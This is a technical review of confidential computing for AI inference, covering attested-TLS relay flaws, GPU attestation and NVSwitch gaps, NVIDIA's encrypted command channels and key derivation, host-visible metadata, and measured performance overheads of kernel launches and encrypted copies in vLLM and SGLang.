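CVE-2026-33697 describes a weakness in the attested TLS of Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI workloads. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both Intel and AMD processors. The developers redesigned attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but the weakness remained, and they had no patch when the entry was published in March 2026. The entry recommends current firmware, strict checks on every field of the report, and ordinary certificates at both ends of the connection, but warns that these measures only reduce the risk. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the finding and describes a plan to fix it. The developers disclosed two more flaws in August, each with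 a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. One let their verifier accept AMD evidence in which the binding field was empty or missing.

The same class of attack affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Contrast, from the German firm Edgeless Systems. Sardar says that the security firm Trail of Bits had assessed Meta's design without finding the relay attack. Meta later updated its specification, but the new version uses the sixth binding. Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July. Sardar and colleagues still listed both systems as vulnerable in September. That month, Privasys, a smaller vendor, stopped sending reports during the handshake and began sending them after the connection is established, as the researchers recommend to everyone.

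Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the attack broke one way of tying evidence to a connection, not the hardware root of trust. Van Lare is head of engineering at Anjuna, which sells a competing design that attests a machine before giving it secrets. The distinction is correct, since the attack uses a real report and forges no signature, but a customer's prompts can still go to the wrong machine.

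The IETF's SEAT working group is writing a standard for attested TLS. An earlier proposal was withdrawn on July 23, 2026, a day after the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, archived its own vulnerable code. A successor proposal changes the binding and adds a second report after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues object that the new binding still contains no shared secret, and that if the second report does stop relays, the first report adds needless complexity. Their objection is in an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, so it does not represent the IETF's position. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the group is making formal verification part of its standards work.

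Not everyone agrees that a binding needs a shared secret. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which puts into the report a hash of the server's own handshake value:

*b* = H(server-role tag, group, *Y*), where *Y* = *gʸ*

The client computes the same hash from the *Y* it received and rejects the connection if the hashes differ. The server creates a new *Y* for each full handshake, so a report made for one connection cannot be used for another. An attacker who stole the server's long-term key would still need that connection's secret *y*. Because *Y* is public, TLSLatch also has to establish that it came from inside the VM. A component in the VM links each *Y* to an active local connection, and the design relies on the VM's approved kernel and TLS software to generate and use *y* properly. TLSLatch needs no change to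 the TLS library, which would make it easier to deploy than most alternatives.

### The switches between GPUs

The CPU's and GPUs' reports do not cover all the equipment in a multi-GPU server. In a B300 server, the GPUs exchange data through NVSwitch chips, and a host program called Fabric Manager sets the routes. The host can divide the eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and assign the groups to different tenants at the same time.

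According to Yin and Wang, a tenant in this arrangement can verify the CPU's evidence, the GPUs' confidential mode and ready state, and whether the links look healthy from inside the VM. The tenant has no signed evidence of which Fabric Manager program is running, how the host configured it, or what routes it has set. Hopper avoided part of the problem by giving one tenant all the attached GPUs, so no other tenant shared the switches. This wasted capacity whenever a tenant needed only two GPUs.

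Yin and Wang ran separate tenants side by side on a B300 and kept them isolated, but their host was cooperating, so the test does not show what a hostile host could do with the routes. Blackwell can encrypt traffic between GPUs, which should leave a hostile host able only to interrupt jobs and expose traffic patterns. The problem is more serious for an inspector who wants to know which GPUs worked together on a training run, because only the host reports the routes.

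### Reliance on NVIDIA's servers

NVIDIA certifies the GPU's key, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values, runs the revocation service and, in Intel's arrangement, issues the verdict on the GPU. If NVIDIA's verification service is slow or down, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, and the client then has to start again. Intel advises customers to program automatic retries and to obtain an NVIDIA access key, since NVIDIA guarantees no level of service without one and may limit requests.

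Customers can run the verifier themselves, but it still downloads reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. A customer could presumably store the reference values, because their signatures can be checked offline. However, the stored copies would not show later revocations, and in Intel's sample the certificates used to verify them expire in late 2027.

A local verifier also doesn't remove the need to trust NVIDIA. Anyone who stole the company's certificate-signing keys, or could compel it to use them, could make a fake GPU pass verification. This matters to governments that want computing they control. Sardar and colleagues quote a spokesperson for Germany's information security office, the BSI, as saying that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty".

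### A delay at start-up

Attestation delays the start of the workload. Published timings are hard to find, and Gu and colleagues give none. Most of the wait probably comes from requests to NVIDIA's servers, because checking a signature takes a processor well under a millisecond. If a verifier made 20 requests one after another at a tenth of a second each, the delay would be two seconds. That is 0.002 percent of a day's operation, or 0.3 percent of a ten-minute rental.

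After that, the GPU handles prompts without producing further reports, so attestation adds no time per request. Sending a report after each TLS handshake adds a small delay to every new connection, because the CPU must produce a fresh report and the client must check it. A client that sends many prompts over one connection has this delay only once. Some customers may also want to repeat the whole check at intervals, because a report describes the machine only at the moment of signing. Repeating the two-second procedure every hour would take 0.06 percent of the time if all work stopped during it. Work probably wouldn't stop, because the GPU signs reports on a separate controller from the cores that run the model.

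## Encrypting the commands sent to an accelerator

Even after a GPU passes attestation, every command to it travels through memory that the host can read and write, so a hostile host could still alter a kernel launch. NVIDIA's confidential mode prevents this by encrypting or authenticating commands and by blocking most of the registers that would let the host control the GPU directly. The extra work makes each command slower to send, and a language model can need hundreds per step.

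### From one secret to 44 keys

The confidential VM and the GPU need keys that are hidden from the host. They establish these keys through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol by which a device authenticates itself, reports measurements and sets up session keys. Gu and colleagues traced this process on an H100. While the GPU is starting, NVIDIA's driver in the VM opens an SPDM session with the GSP, the controller that manages the GPU's resources. The two sides agree on a shared master secret, which the host can't derive even if it relays every message, as in a TLS handshake.

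Neither side encrypts traffic with the master secret itself. Each uses it to compute a set of working keys, in outline:

k = KDF(S, label)

Here S is the master secret, the label states what the key is for, and KDF is a one-way function. Both ends use the same labels, so they arrive at the same keys without exchanging anything further. Someone who obtained one working key could not calculate S or any of the other keys from it. On the H100, the result is 44 keys:

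| Part of the GPU | Traffic the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Driver commands and the GPU's replies | 2 |
| GSP | Small memory transfers by the driver | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work from user programs and from the driver | 4 |
| SEC2 | Orders to wipe memory | 2 |
| Eight copy engines | Data moving between CPU and GPU | 32 |

The copy engines account for most of the keys because each engine has one for every combination of direction (to or from the GPU) and privilege (user or kernel). The CUDA library inside an ordinary program uses the user keys, and the driver uses the kernel keys, so an attacker who got the user keys from a hijacked program could not use them to forge the driver's commands. Separate keys for each direction stop the host from sending the CPU's own message back to the CPU as if it came from the GPU.

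The separation is limited because all channels that use the same copy engine at the same privilege level share its keys. But each channel keeps its own message counters, which protect it against replayed messages.

Unlike the other engines, SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it. It has keys for messages from the CPU but none for messages to the CPU. Gu and colleagues do not know why NVIDIA designed it this way.

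### One command from the driver to the GPU

When the driver sends an order to the GSP, the command goes through these steps:

1. The driver fills in a header with a sequence number and the number of queue slots that the command will take up.
2. It encrypts the command's contents in the VM's private memory, using the key for traffic from the CPU to the GSP, and puts the authentication tag in the header.
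3. It adds a checksum and copies the header and the encrypted contents to a command queue in the staging buffer, which the host can read.
4. The GSP fetches the command and verifies the checksum and the tag.
5. If both are correct, the GSP decrypts the contents and carries out the command.
6. It encrypts its reply with the key for the opposite direction and puts it in a status queue, where the driver verifies and decrypts it.

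A kernel launch probably takes a different route. Launches come from the CUDA library, which is closed source, so Gu and colleagues could see only that it collects keys for SEC2 and for the copy engines. They could see more of a related process in NVIDIA's open-source driver for unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU as programs need it.

In confidential mode, that driver first has SEC2 set up 16 launch channels inside the GPU's protected memory. For each piece of work, the driver encrypts the commands and a separate instruction to run them. A fixed command in the launch channel decrypts the run instruction, which then decrypts the commands and starts them on a copy engine. A companion channel resets the launch channel for its next use. If CUDA launches follow a similar path, some of their added delay would come from this chain of operations rather than from the cipher.

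### The register firewall

Encrypted commands would achieve little if the host could write directly to the GPU's control registers. At start-up, the GPU sets up a firewall, which NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler, that blocks access to most of the register window. The driver inside the VM also loses direct access to the GPU's protected memory, so it must use the encrypted route even to write a few bytes.

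When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100, 99.78 percent of the register fields read zero in confidential mode. In ordinary mode, 80.25 percent of the same reads returned error codes. Replacing errors with zeros is itself useful because an attacker can no longer tell a protected register from an address that has no register.

The 1,042 fields that still returned values are harder to judge. The host needs some access to manage the GPU. For example, Asad and Grunseid used a register in this window to turn confidential mode on and off between tests. Gu and colleagues identified one small leak through the window, a pointer that advances whenever the GPU logs a memory fault. They consider the risk low because faults are rare. Their program only read the registers, so it did not show which ones the host can still write to, and a writable register could be far more dangerous than a readable one.

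### What the host can still see

Encryption hides the contents of a driver command but not the metadata around it. Gu and colleagues dumped the staging buffer from the hypervisor and found the queue headers in plain text, along with a table of 129 memory addresses that locates every slot in both queues. The table is easy to find because its first entry is its own address, so the host only has to look for a 4,096-byte page that starts with that page's address.

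An attacker with this table can watch each command arrive and see when the GPU answers. The header also gives the number of slots a command occupies. When that number is more than one, the attacker can use it to identify the type of command with high accuracy. A host could therefore log the driver's activity without decrypting anything.

The host can also change the pointers that mark the next slot to read or write. According to Gu and colleagues, this could make the GPU skip commands, repeat them or run them in the wrong order, which would partly undermine the integrity of execution. They do not report a working exploit. The message counters should make the GPU reject a repeated command, so the most likely result may be a stall, which the host could already cause by cutting the power.

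Gu and colleagues also timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that timed the replies could distinguish large transfers from small ones. They suggest making every request take the same time or adding random delays. The leak concerns only the driver's own management traffic, because prompts and model weights go through the copy engines.

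The unprotected completion signals are potentially more serious. When the GPU finishes a task, it updates a semaphore, a number in an agreed memory location that the driver watches. SEC2 can't encrypt, so its semaphores are in plain text and the host can alter them. SEC2 also wipes GPU memory that a program has freed. The host can read the wipe orders and see when the tenant releases memory, but it can't change them without failing an authentication check. However, it could forge the signal that a wipe has finished, and the driver might then reuse memory that still held old data. The firewall would still keep the host out of that memory, so the data would be more likely to leak to another program in the same VM than to the host.

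SEC2's command queue has a similar weakness. A host could redirect the queue to its own commands, but SEC2 should refuse to run them because they would lack valid authentication codes.

None of these findings exposes prompts, answers or weights. They come from a setup with a single H100 GPU and two driver versions (550.54.15 and 570.86.15), and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA. The company had already added separate keys for memory wiping during the study. One of those keys is still unused, and Gu and colleagues think it may eventually encrypt the wipe orders. The largest gap in their analysis is CUDA, which handles the most sensitive traffic. They list its confidentiality and integrity as unknown.

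### The time added to each launch

Two vendors have measured how much longer a kernel launch takes in confidential mode on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid tested a B200 with a small program that used no AI framework. Verma and Drean of Tinfoil tested a B300 in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026). Tinfoil sells AI inference inside confidential hardware, so it has reason both to promote the technology and to find out what slows it down.

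| Operation | Off (µs) | On (µs) | Added (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200: one kernel launch | 3.45 | 15.7 | 12.25 |
| B200: waiting for the GPU, without a launch | 1.62 | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| B300: one kernel launch | 7.4 | 26 | 18.6 |
| B300: one launch, then waiting for its result | 14 | 55 | 41 |

The two sets of results differ even with protections off, probably because the test programs and servers differ as well as the chips. In both, a launch takes roughly four times as long in confidential mode. Verma and Drean found that it takes only about twice as long on Hopper, and that the overhead on Blackwell doubles when moving from one GPU to multiple GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch with eight GPUs.

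Asad and Grunseid use the B200 result to predict how much slower a model will generate text:

extra time per step = N × c

N is the number of launches in a decode step and c is the added time per launch, about 12 microseconds. If a step takes time T with protections off, the share of throughput lost is:

overhead = N × c / (T + N × c)

On a real server running Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on vLLM, a widely used serving program, turning the protections on cut throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, an overhead of 33 percent. Each step produced one token for each of eight requests, so it took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds, with protections off and 6.79 milliseconds with them on, a difference of 2.28 milliseconds. With about 185 launches per step, the formula predicts a difference of 185 × 12 microseconds, or 2.22 milliseconds.

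The formula also shows why the percentage loss in throughput is smaller on busy servers. If the step took 20 milliseconds, as it might with a larger model or many more requests in the batch, the same 2.28 milliseconds would reduce throughput by only 10 percent.

Asad and Grunseid get 185 by dividing the total extra time by the time added per launch, and say this equals the number of pieces into which vLLM splits the step. The match is less convincing than it looks, because they do not show how they counted the pieces. Later in the paper, they instead attribute vLLM's slowdown at this batch size to a blocked copy of each new token back to the CPU.

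Their synthetic 36-layer model is a cleaner test because its launch count is known. When the CPU sent all 181 launches one by one, which programmers call eager mode, a step took 2,644 microseconds with protections off and 6,358 with them on. The extra 3,714 microseconds come to about 20 per launch, so 12 microseconds is best read as a minimum. The step also copies one result back to the CPU, but that copy took only about 5 microseconds in a smaller version of the test, too little to account for the difference. If the GPU was computing during some of the added launch time, the true added time per launch was even higher.

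### Replaying launches with a CUDA graph

A CUDA graph greatly reduces the number of commands. The program records a fixed sequence of launches once, and the CPU then replays the whole sequence with a single command. Asad and Grunseid recorded the entire synthetic step in this way:

| Mode | Off (µs per step) | On (µs per step) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2,644 | 6,358 | 2.41 |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 | 2,589 | 1.04 |

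The graph shortens the step by 59 percent with protections on, but by only 5 percent with them off. An operator who saw little benefit from graphs on an ordinary server would therefore have good reason to use them on a confidential one.

Real servers do not reach a ratio of 1.04 as easily, because they rarely record the whole step in one graph. A graph suits work that is the same every time, but the work in a model's attention layers depends on how long each conversation is. In the vLLM test, the software split its graphs at every attention layer and had to start each piece separately. Partial graphs still help a great deal. In eager mode, the same server fell from 246 to 127 tokens per second. If it was handling the same eight requests, each step took about 30 milliseconds longer, equivalent to 2,500 launches at 12 microseconds each or 1,500 at 20. Verma and Drean found that eager mode added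 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's decode overhead compared with its default graphs.

Graphs can nearly eliminate the launch overhead when little else interferes. Asad and Grunseid served Nemotron-3-Super-120B on one B200, using graphs for decoding, and measured an overhead of 1.7 to 2.8 percent. Because of that model's design, the server also has to finish each step before preparing the next, which avoids most of the slowdown from the blocked copy.

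Most serving programs use graphs by default, so ordinary chatbots already benefit. The exceptions are programs that need to intervene in the middle of a step. Verma and Drean mention that interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internal workings, had to run in eager mode. Such research is likely to be much slower on a confidential GPU than ordinary inference with the same model.

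### When launches do not explain the slowdown

Yin and Wang reached a different conclusion about vLLM. They served Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 with 128 simultaneous requests and found that the confidential server had 26 percent lower throughput than the ordinary one. After profiling, they attributed nearly all of the loss to small data copies. Running the model in eager mode slowed both servers equally, and recording the full step in one graph did slightly worse than recording it in pieces.

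Their most telling result came when they configured vLLM to finish each step before preparing the next, in both modes. A step then took 26.56 milliseconds with protections off and 26.92 with them on, a difference of 0.36 milliseconds. The difference would have been 2.2 milliseconds if vLLM had made 185 launches and the GPU had waited an extra 12 microseconds for each.

These results are consistent with the slow launches that the other two teams measured, because a CPU does not normally wait for one kernel to finish before sending the next. It can queue launches while the GPU is busy, so the added launch time causes no delay unless the GPU runs out of work. At 15.7 microseconds each, 185 launches take 2.9 milliseconds, well within a 26-millisecond step. They would also fit within the 4.5-millisecond step of Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, so something else probably kept the CPU from working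 ahead there. The blocked copy is the obvious candidate, because a CPU waiting for one token can't send the launches for the next.

The formula is therefore most useful for small models, small batches and software that runs in eager mode. On a busy server with a large model, it probably overestimates the slowdown. Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, but the gap between 0.36 and 2.2 milliseconds is too large to dismiss as noise.

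### An unexplained delay inside NVIDIA's software

Nobody outside NVIDIA has fully explained why a launch takes longer. Encryption seems to account for only a small part of the delay. In the vLLM test, cryptographic code used only 0.5 percent of CPU time, and Verma and Drean found that most of the delay came from setup before the encryption began. They call the cause of the jump between one GPU and several a mystery that NVIDIA is better placed to explain.

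Asad and Grunseid blame slower kernel launches on the encrypted command channel to the GSP, which they identified by tracing system calls. This fits poorly with Gu and colleagues' finding that the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, because launches come from the CUDA library. Asad and Grunseid cite that work in support of their explanation, but Gu and colleagues did not time kernel launches. Both could be right if Blackwell sends launches by a different route from Hopper, or if each launch also requires the driver to do something.

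The cause of the launch delay is harder to determine in confidential mode because NVIDIA disables its kernel-profiling tools and fine-grained GPU timers, whose detailed timings could leak information about protected data. Outsiders have to infer the cause from total times and CPU observations. Since most of the delay is not encryption, a faster cipher would do little to reduce it. Verma and Drean expect that NVIDIA can fix the delay.

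### Huawei's Ascend-CC

NVIDIA's protections fail if an attacker breaks into the confidential VM. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens et al., 2024) describes a prototype that does not trust the CPU. The researchers, most of them at Huawei, modified the firmware of the company's Ascend 910A accelerator. The host needs no confidential VM and sends unencrypted commands, which the accelerator checks against the model supplied by the model's owner.

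The model's owner and the data's owner each agree a separate key with the accelerator, K_M and K_D. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication. The owner also computes an authentication code, B, over those programs in the order in which they should run. The host copies the encrypted model to the accelerator and writes a queue of tasks, each with the memory address of the program it will run. It then sends the list of addresses to the data's owner, who returns two codes:

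P₁ = MAC(K_D, addresses) and P₂ = MAC(K_D, B)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only someone with the key can compute. When the host orders the accelerator to run the model, the accelerator first removes the host's access to the model, the data and the task queue. It then recomputes P₁ from the addresses in the queue, decrypts the programs, and uses P₂ to check their contents and order. If the host has inserted, removed or redirected a task, the codes do not match and the accelerator stops. It decrypts the weights only after these checks. After the model runs, the accelerator encrypts the output and gives the host access to the encrypted copy.

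These steps must happen in this order. If the accelerator decrypted the weights before removing the host's access, the host could read them in the meantime. If the host could still write to the queue after the check, it could add a command to copy the weights into the output.

Checking a whole sequence of commands together avoids the overhead of encrypting each one, much as a CUDA graph avoids the overhead of sending each one. Dhar and colleagues measured an overhead generally below 0.1 percent on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On GPT-Neo, with only 125 million parameters, the overhead was 16 percent with a 50-token input and 0.91 percent with about 2,000 tokens. Loading GPT-Neo also took 50 to 71 percent longer.

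The Llama figures do not show that Huawei's method is faster than NVIDIA's, because each run of a large model took seconds on the 910A and a fixed delay added very little to the total. Encrypting or decrypting the data typically took on the order of 100 microseconds. That would be about 2 percent of the 4.5-millisecond step in Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, not counting the prototype's other checks.

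The design also makes a service harder to run. Because the host must not see the prompt, the user's own device has to split the text into tokens and encrypt them, which the researchers suggest doing in a browser extension. The data's owner has to approve the program addresses when the model loads. The prototype serves only one tenant at a time, which the researchers defend by noting that a large model fills the accelerator's memory anyway. But commercial services batch requests from many users to keep their chips busy, and giving up this batching could reduce throughput far more than the encryption does.

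## Copying data between the CPU and the accelerator

Confidential mode also changes how data crosses PCIe. On an ordinary server, the driver gives one of the GPU's copy engines the data's address, and the engine reads the data directly from the CPU's memory while the CPU does other work. This is called direct memory access (DMA).

The GPU cannot read a confidential VM's private memory, so a CPU core encrypts the data with AES-GCM and writes the result to the staging buffer. The copy engine then fetches the encrypted data across PCIe, decrypts it and stores it in the GPU's protected memory. Data coming back takes the same route in reverse, and a CPU core decrypts it at the end.

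Asad and Grunseid observed this route while copying 8.25 GiB from a B200 to a VM. The CPU made 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 kilobytes each, which matches the size of the driver's staging buffers. They also found that only the VM's disk and network traffic used SWIOTLB, the Linux kernel's general-purpose pool for devices that can't reach a VM's memory. Enlarging that pool would therefore probably not speed up the GPU, although Verma and Drean suggest that it may be the staging area.

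### Small copies and large copies

Encryption time depends on size in two different ways. For copies of 64 kilobytes or less, Asad and Grunseid measured a fixed 3 to 6 microseconds, mostly spent setting up the cipher. For copies of a megabyte or more, the time grows with the amount of data:

encryption time ≈ 0.1 nanoseconds × number of bytes

Encryption limits the speed to roughly 10 GB/s, or about a tenth of a second per gigabyte. The full copy takes longer than the encryption alone, especially for small copies. The times per copy below are calculated from the measured speeds.

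| Copy size | Speed (GB/s) | Time per copy (µs) | Share of one CPU core spent on encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 | 31 | 9% |
| 64 KB | 1.86 | 35 | 9% |
| 256 KB | 4.93 | 53 | 28% |
| 1 MB | 7.21 | 145 | 50% |
| 64 MB | 9.64 | 7,000 | 77% |

A 4-kilobyte copy takes about 31 microseconds, and the cipher takes up only a few of those. Yin and Wang got a similar result on a B300, where copying 32 bytes back to the CPU took 40 microseconds in confidential mode and 17 in ordinary mode. Elsewhere they estimate a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds per copy, but they inferred that figure from a profile of a serving program, and it probably includes time spent waiting for something else.

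Copies are limited to 10 GB/s because a single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU. One core of the Xeon in Asad and Grunseid's server can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s, and copies reached 72 percent of that. NVIDIA's software runs each GPU's secure session on one thread, so the encryption can't be spread across other cores. Adding threads to the program slowed copies to the GPU from 10.2 GB/s with one thread to 5.4 GB/s with sixteen.

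Yin and Wang found that opening more CUDA contexts on the same GPU increases the total copy speed. A context is a program's own workspace on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid conclude that only adding GPUs can increase the total, but their thread test used a single context. On a B300, one context copied data to the GPU at 11.3 GB/s, compared with 55.5 GB/s in ordinary mode, while several processes with a context each reached a combined 34.2 GB/s. The limit therefore applies to each context, not to the GPU as a whole. Serving programs normally open one context per GPU, so the limit will still affect most operators.

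A faster cipher would not raise the maximum copy speed much. When Yin and Wang turned off the processor's AES instructions, the combined speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, which confirms that the CPU encrypts data as part of the copy. But when they turned off only the wider versions of those instructions, which encrypt more data at once, the speed fell by just 3.4 percent.

### Loading 400 GB of weights

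Slow bulk copies matter most when a server loads a model. Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s in their copy tests, but in another part of the same paper they give 3.5 GB/s in confidential mode and 51.6 GB/s in ordinary mode. They do not reconcile the two confidential figures. For a model with 400 GB of weights, the difference is more than a minute:

| Copy speed | Time to copy 400 GB |
|---|---|
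| 51.6 GB/s (protections off) | 7.8 seconds |
| 10 GB/s (protections on) | 40 seconds |
| 3.5 GB/s (protections on) | 114 seconds |

These times assume that all the data goes through one GPU's connection. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the operator would have to divide this model among several GPUs, each with its own secure session. Eight GPUs loading 50 GB each at the same time would take 5 seconds at 10 GB/s per GPU, or 14 seconds at 3.5 GB/s, if the disks and CPUs kept up.

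Either delay hardly affects a server that runs the same model for weeks. The delays matter more to an operator who often switches models, or who keeps part of a model in CPU memory and copies it over as needed. Asad and Grunseid advise against splitting a model this way in confidential mode.

### Why pinned memory becomes the slow path

Programmers who want fast copies normally use pinned memory. The operating system can move a program's ordinary memory or write it out to disk, so a GPU can't safely read it directly. The driver therefore copies the data to a fixed location first. Pinned memory stays in place, so the GPU can read it without that extra copy.

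In confidential mode, the GPU can't read the VM's private memory whether or not it is pinned. Pinning then has no benefit, and on current software it even slows the copy down, as Verma and Drean found on a B300:

| Memory used for copies to the GPU | Off (GB/s) | On (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 55.7 | 4–11 |
| Ordinary | 19.2 | 15.0 |

Encryption on the CPU explains why pinned copies lose most of their speed, but not why they end up slower than ordinary copies, which also need encryption. Verma and Drean guess that NVIDIA has not optimized the pinned path for confidential mode. One clue is that ordinary copies reached 15.0 GB/s, more than a single core could encrypt in Asad and Grunseid's tests, so they may use more than one core. But the two teams had different servers, and neither tested this idea. The wide range of speeds for pinned copies might also explain why Asad and Grunseid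 got both 3.5 and 10 GB/s.

Anyone who can change the serving program can fix this easily. NVIDIA changed its own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, to use ordinary memory instead of pinned memory for some copies when confidential mode is on. Asad and Grunseid made a similar change to SGLang, another widely used serving program.

### A tiny copy that stops the scheduler

Copy speed has little effect on text generation because each step moves only a few kilobytes. The larger loss comes from one very small copy at the end of the step, which transfers the token the GPU has chosen for each request. The scheduler, the part of the serving program that decides what to run next, needs those tokens.

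On an ordinary server, the scheduler requests this copy in the background. The request returns at once, so the scheduler can prepare the next step while the GPU works on the current one. Because of this overlap, the GPU's next commands are ready by the time it finishes.

In confidential mode, the same request does not return until the copy is complete, because the CPU has to take part in the copy. The scheduler waits for the GPU to finish the step and for the tokens to arrive before it starts preparing the next step, and the GPU is idle during that preparation.

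Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on one B200 running an unmodified version of SGLang:

| Simultaneous requests | Off (tokens/s) | On (tokens/s) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% |
| 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% |
| 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |

With 64 requests, the time per output token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. Copying the data should account for only about 0.03 to 0.04 milliseconds of that 2.8-millisecond increase. The rest is probably mostly idle time, because GPU utilization fell from 74 to 57 percent in the same test and power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts.

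The overhead from slow kernel launches shrinks as a server handles more requests at once, but the overhead from copying data did not, probably because the scheduler has more to prepare for a larger batch. The idle time between steps therefore grows along with the time each step takes.

### Moving the wait to another thread

The scheduler can avoid the wait by handing the copy to a worker thread. The copy then blocks the worker while the scheduler prepares the next step. Verma and Drean say that TensorRT-LLM and NVIDIA's modified version of SGLang work this way. On Blackwell, they found that confidential mode added as little as 1 percent to the time between tokens with such software. With vLLM, which lacked the change, it added about 30 percent under heavy load and more than 100 percent with few requests.

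Asad and Grunseid tested a patched SGLang on one B200 and found little overhead left. With 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, the confidential server ranged from 0.2 percent faster than the ordinary one to 0.6 percent slower. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median overhead was 1.2 percent and the worst was 6.5 percent, for long prompts with long answers.

However, the patched test used Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times the size of Qwen3-8B. Each step takes longer with a larger model, so the same idle gap would have been a smaller share of the total even without the patch. Asad and Grunseid give no unpatched result for Qwen2.5-72B. Their single-GPU result is better evidence that the patch works, because the worker thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the ordinary server. They don't name the model used, but the times are close to those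 of Qwen3-8B.

The patched software included two other changes. It no longer pinned memory, and Asad and Grunseid gave the autotuner, which times several versions of a GPU function and picks the fastest, a timer that still works in confidential mode. Their results do not show how much each change contributed.

### Yin and Wang's study of vLLM

*The Serialized Bridge* is the most detailed study of these copies. Yin and Wang compared confidential and ordinary mode on a B300 and on the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card without NVLink, and repeated some tests on an older H200. The title refers to copies having to go one at a time. In one test, sixteen CUDA streams, which are queues that normally let a GPU do several things at once, each copied 32 bytes. On the B300, the extra streams cut the average time per copy from 17 to 13 microseconds in ordinary mode, but only from 40 to 39 in confidential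 mode.

Faster GPUs lose a larger share of their throughput to copying overhead. The vLLM workload that lost 26 percent of its throughput on the B300 lost only about 10 percent on the RTX Pro 6000, because the B300 finishes its computation sooner while the copies take about as long.

The small copies that Yin and Wang blamed for the B300's loss carried lists of positions. At each decode step, vLLM created six of these lists in freshly pinned memory and sent them to the GPU. Each copy took an average of 32 microseconds in ordinary mode and 1,389 in confidential mode, or 44 times as long. Copies into memory that vLLM had already set aside took only 1.2 times as long in confidential mode, averaging 31 microseconds instead of 25.

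Yin and Wang tried reusing the pinned memory, but it did not help. Combining the copies saved only one millisecond of a step that took about 31. The copies may therefore have been slow because they were waiting for other transfers, which a profiler would record as part of the copy time. Only changing when vLLM's scheduler did its work made a large difference.

Yin and Wang did this by turning off overlap in vLLM's settings, which made step times almost equal on the confidential and ordinary servers. With 128 requests, the confidential server produced 3,550 tokens per second by default and 4,104 with overlap off. The ordinary server produced 4,522 by default, so the change recovered 57 percent of the loss. Most of the remaining loss came from working without overlap, which also slowed the ordinary server to 4,153 tokens per second. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through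 only a few of its many subnetworks, an overhead of about 5 percent remained.

Yin and Wang then wrote a 30-line patch that, like the one for SGLang, moves the blocked copy to a worker thread. With 512 requests on a B300, the results were:

| Configuration | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Protections off, default | 6,020 |
| Protections on, default | 5,026 |
| Protections on, overlap turned off | 5,004 |
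| Protections on, worker thread | 5,518 |

The patch recovered 492 of the 994 tokens per second lost in confidential mode, or about half. With 128 requests, it recovered about 31 percent. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the patch closes up to 92 percent of the gap. The patched server reached 92 percent of the ordinary server's throughput, which is a different measure.

That is much less than Asad and Grunseid's patches seem to have recovered on SGLang. The programs and models differed, and Yin and Wang had to return the B300 before they could repeat the test. On an H200, the same idea raised vLLM's confidential throughput by 6 to 7 percent. A worker thread clearly helps, but the share of the loss it recovers seems to depend on the rest of the serving program.

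### Loading models and restoring caches

Yin and Wang also sped up model loading. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, which has 59 GiB of weights, on a B300 in confidential mode. With eight threads it took 57 seconds, and an existing fast loader took 36. Their loader, which spreads the copies over eight CUDA contexts, took 20 seconds, or 8.4 if the contexts were already open.

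The paper describes this as a 34-fold slowdown in model loading, but all of these runs were in confidential mode, so the ratio compares a slow loader with a fast one and does not measure the time the protections add. At 10 GB/s, 59 GiB would take about 6 seconds to copy, so most of the 287 seconds came from how the default loader handles files and splits up copies. The fast loader's 8.4 seconds excludes opening and closing the eight contexts, which took about 9 seconds in total.

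Restoring a saved conversation also makes the user wait while the server copies a lot of data. When GPU memory fills up, a server can move key-value caches to the CPU's memory and copy them back when the user sends another message. Yin and Wang restored 1.1 GiB per request with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The time to the first token rose from 405 milliseconds in ordinary mode to 935 milliseconds in confidential mode.

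The slower copy can explain only about 85 of those 530 extra milliseconds. Yin and Wang attribute the rest to the restored cache and the scheduler's small copies competing for the same channel. Turning off overlap in vLLM brought the time down to 413 milliseconds. That is less than the slower copy alone would suggest, so although turning off overlap clearly helped, the exact size of the improvement is doubtful.

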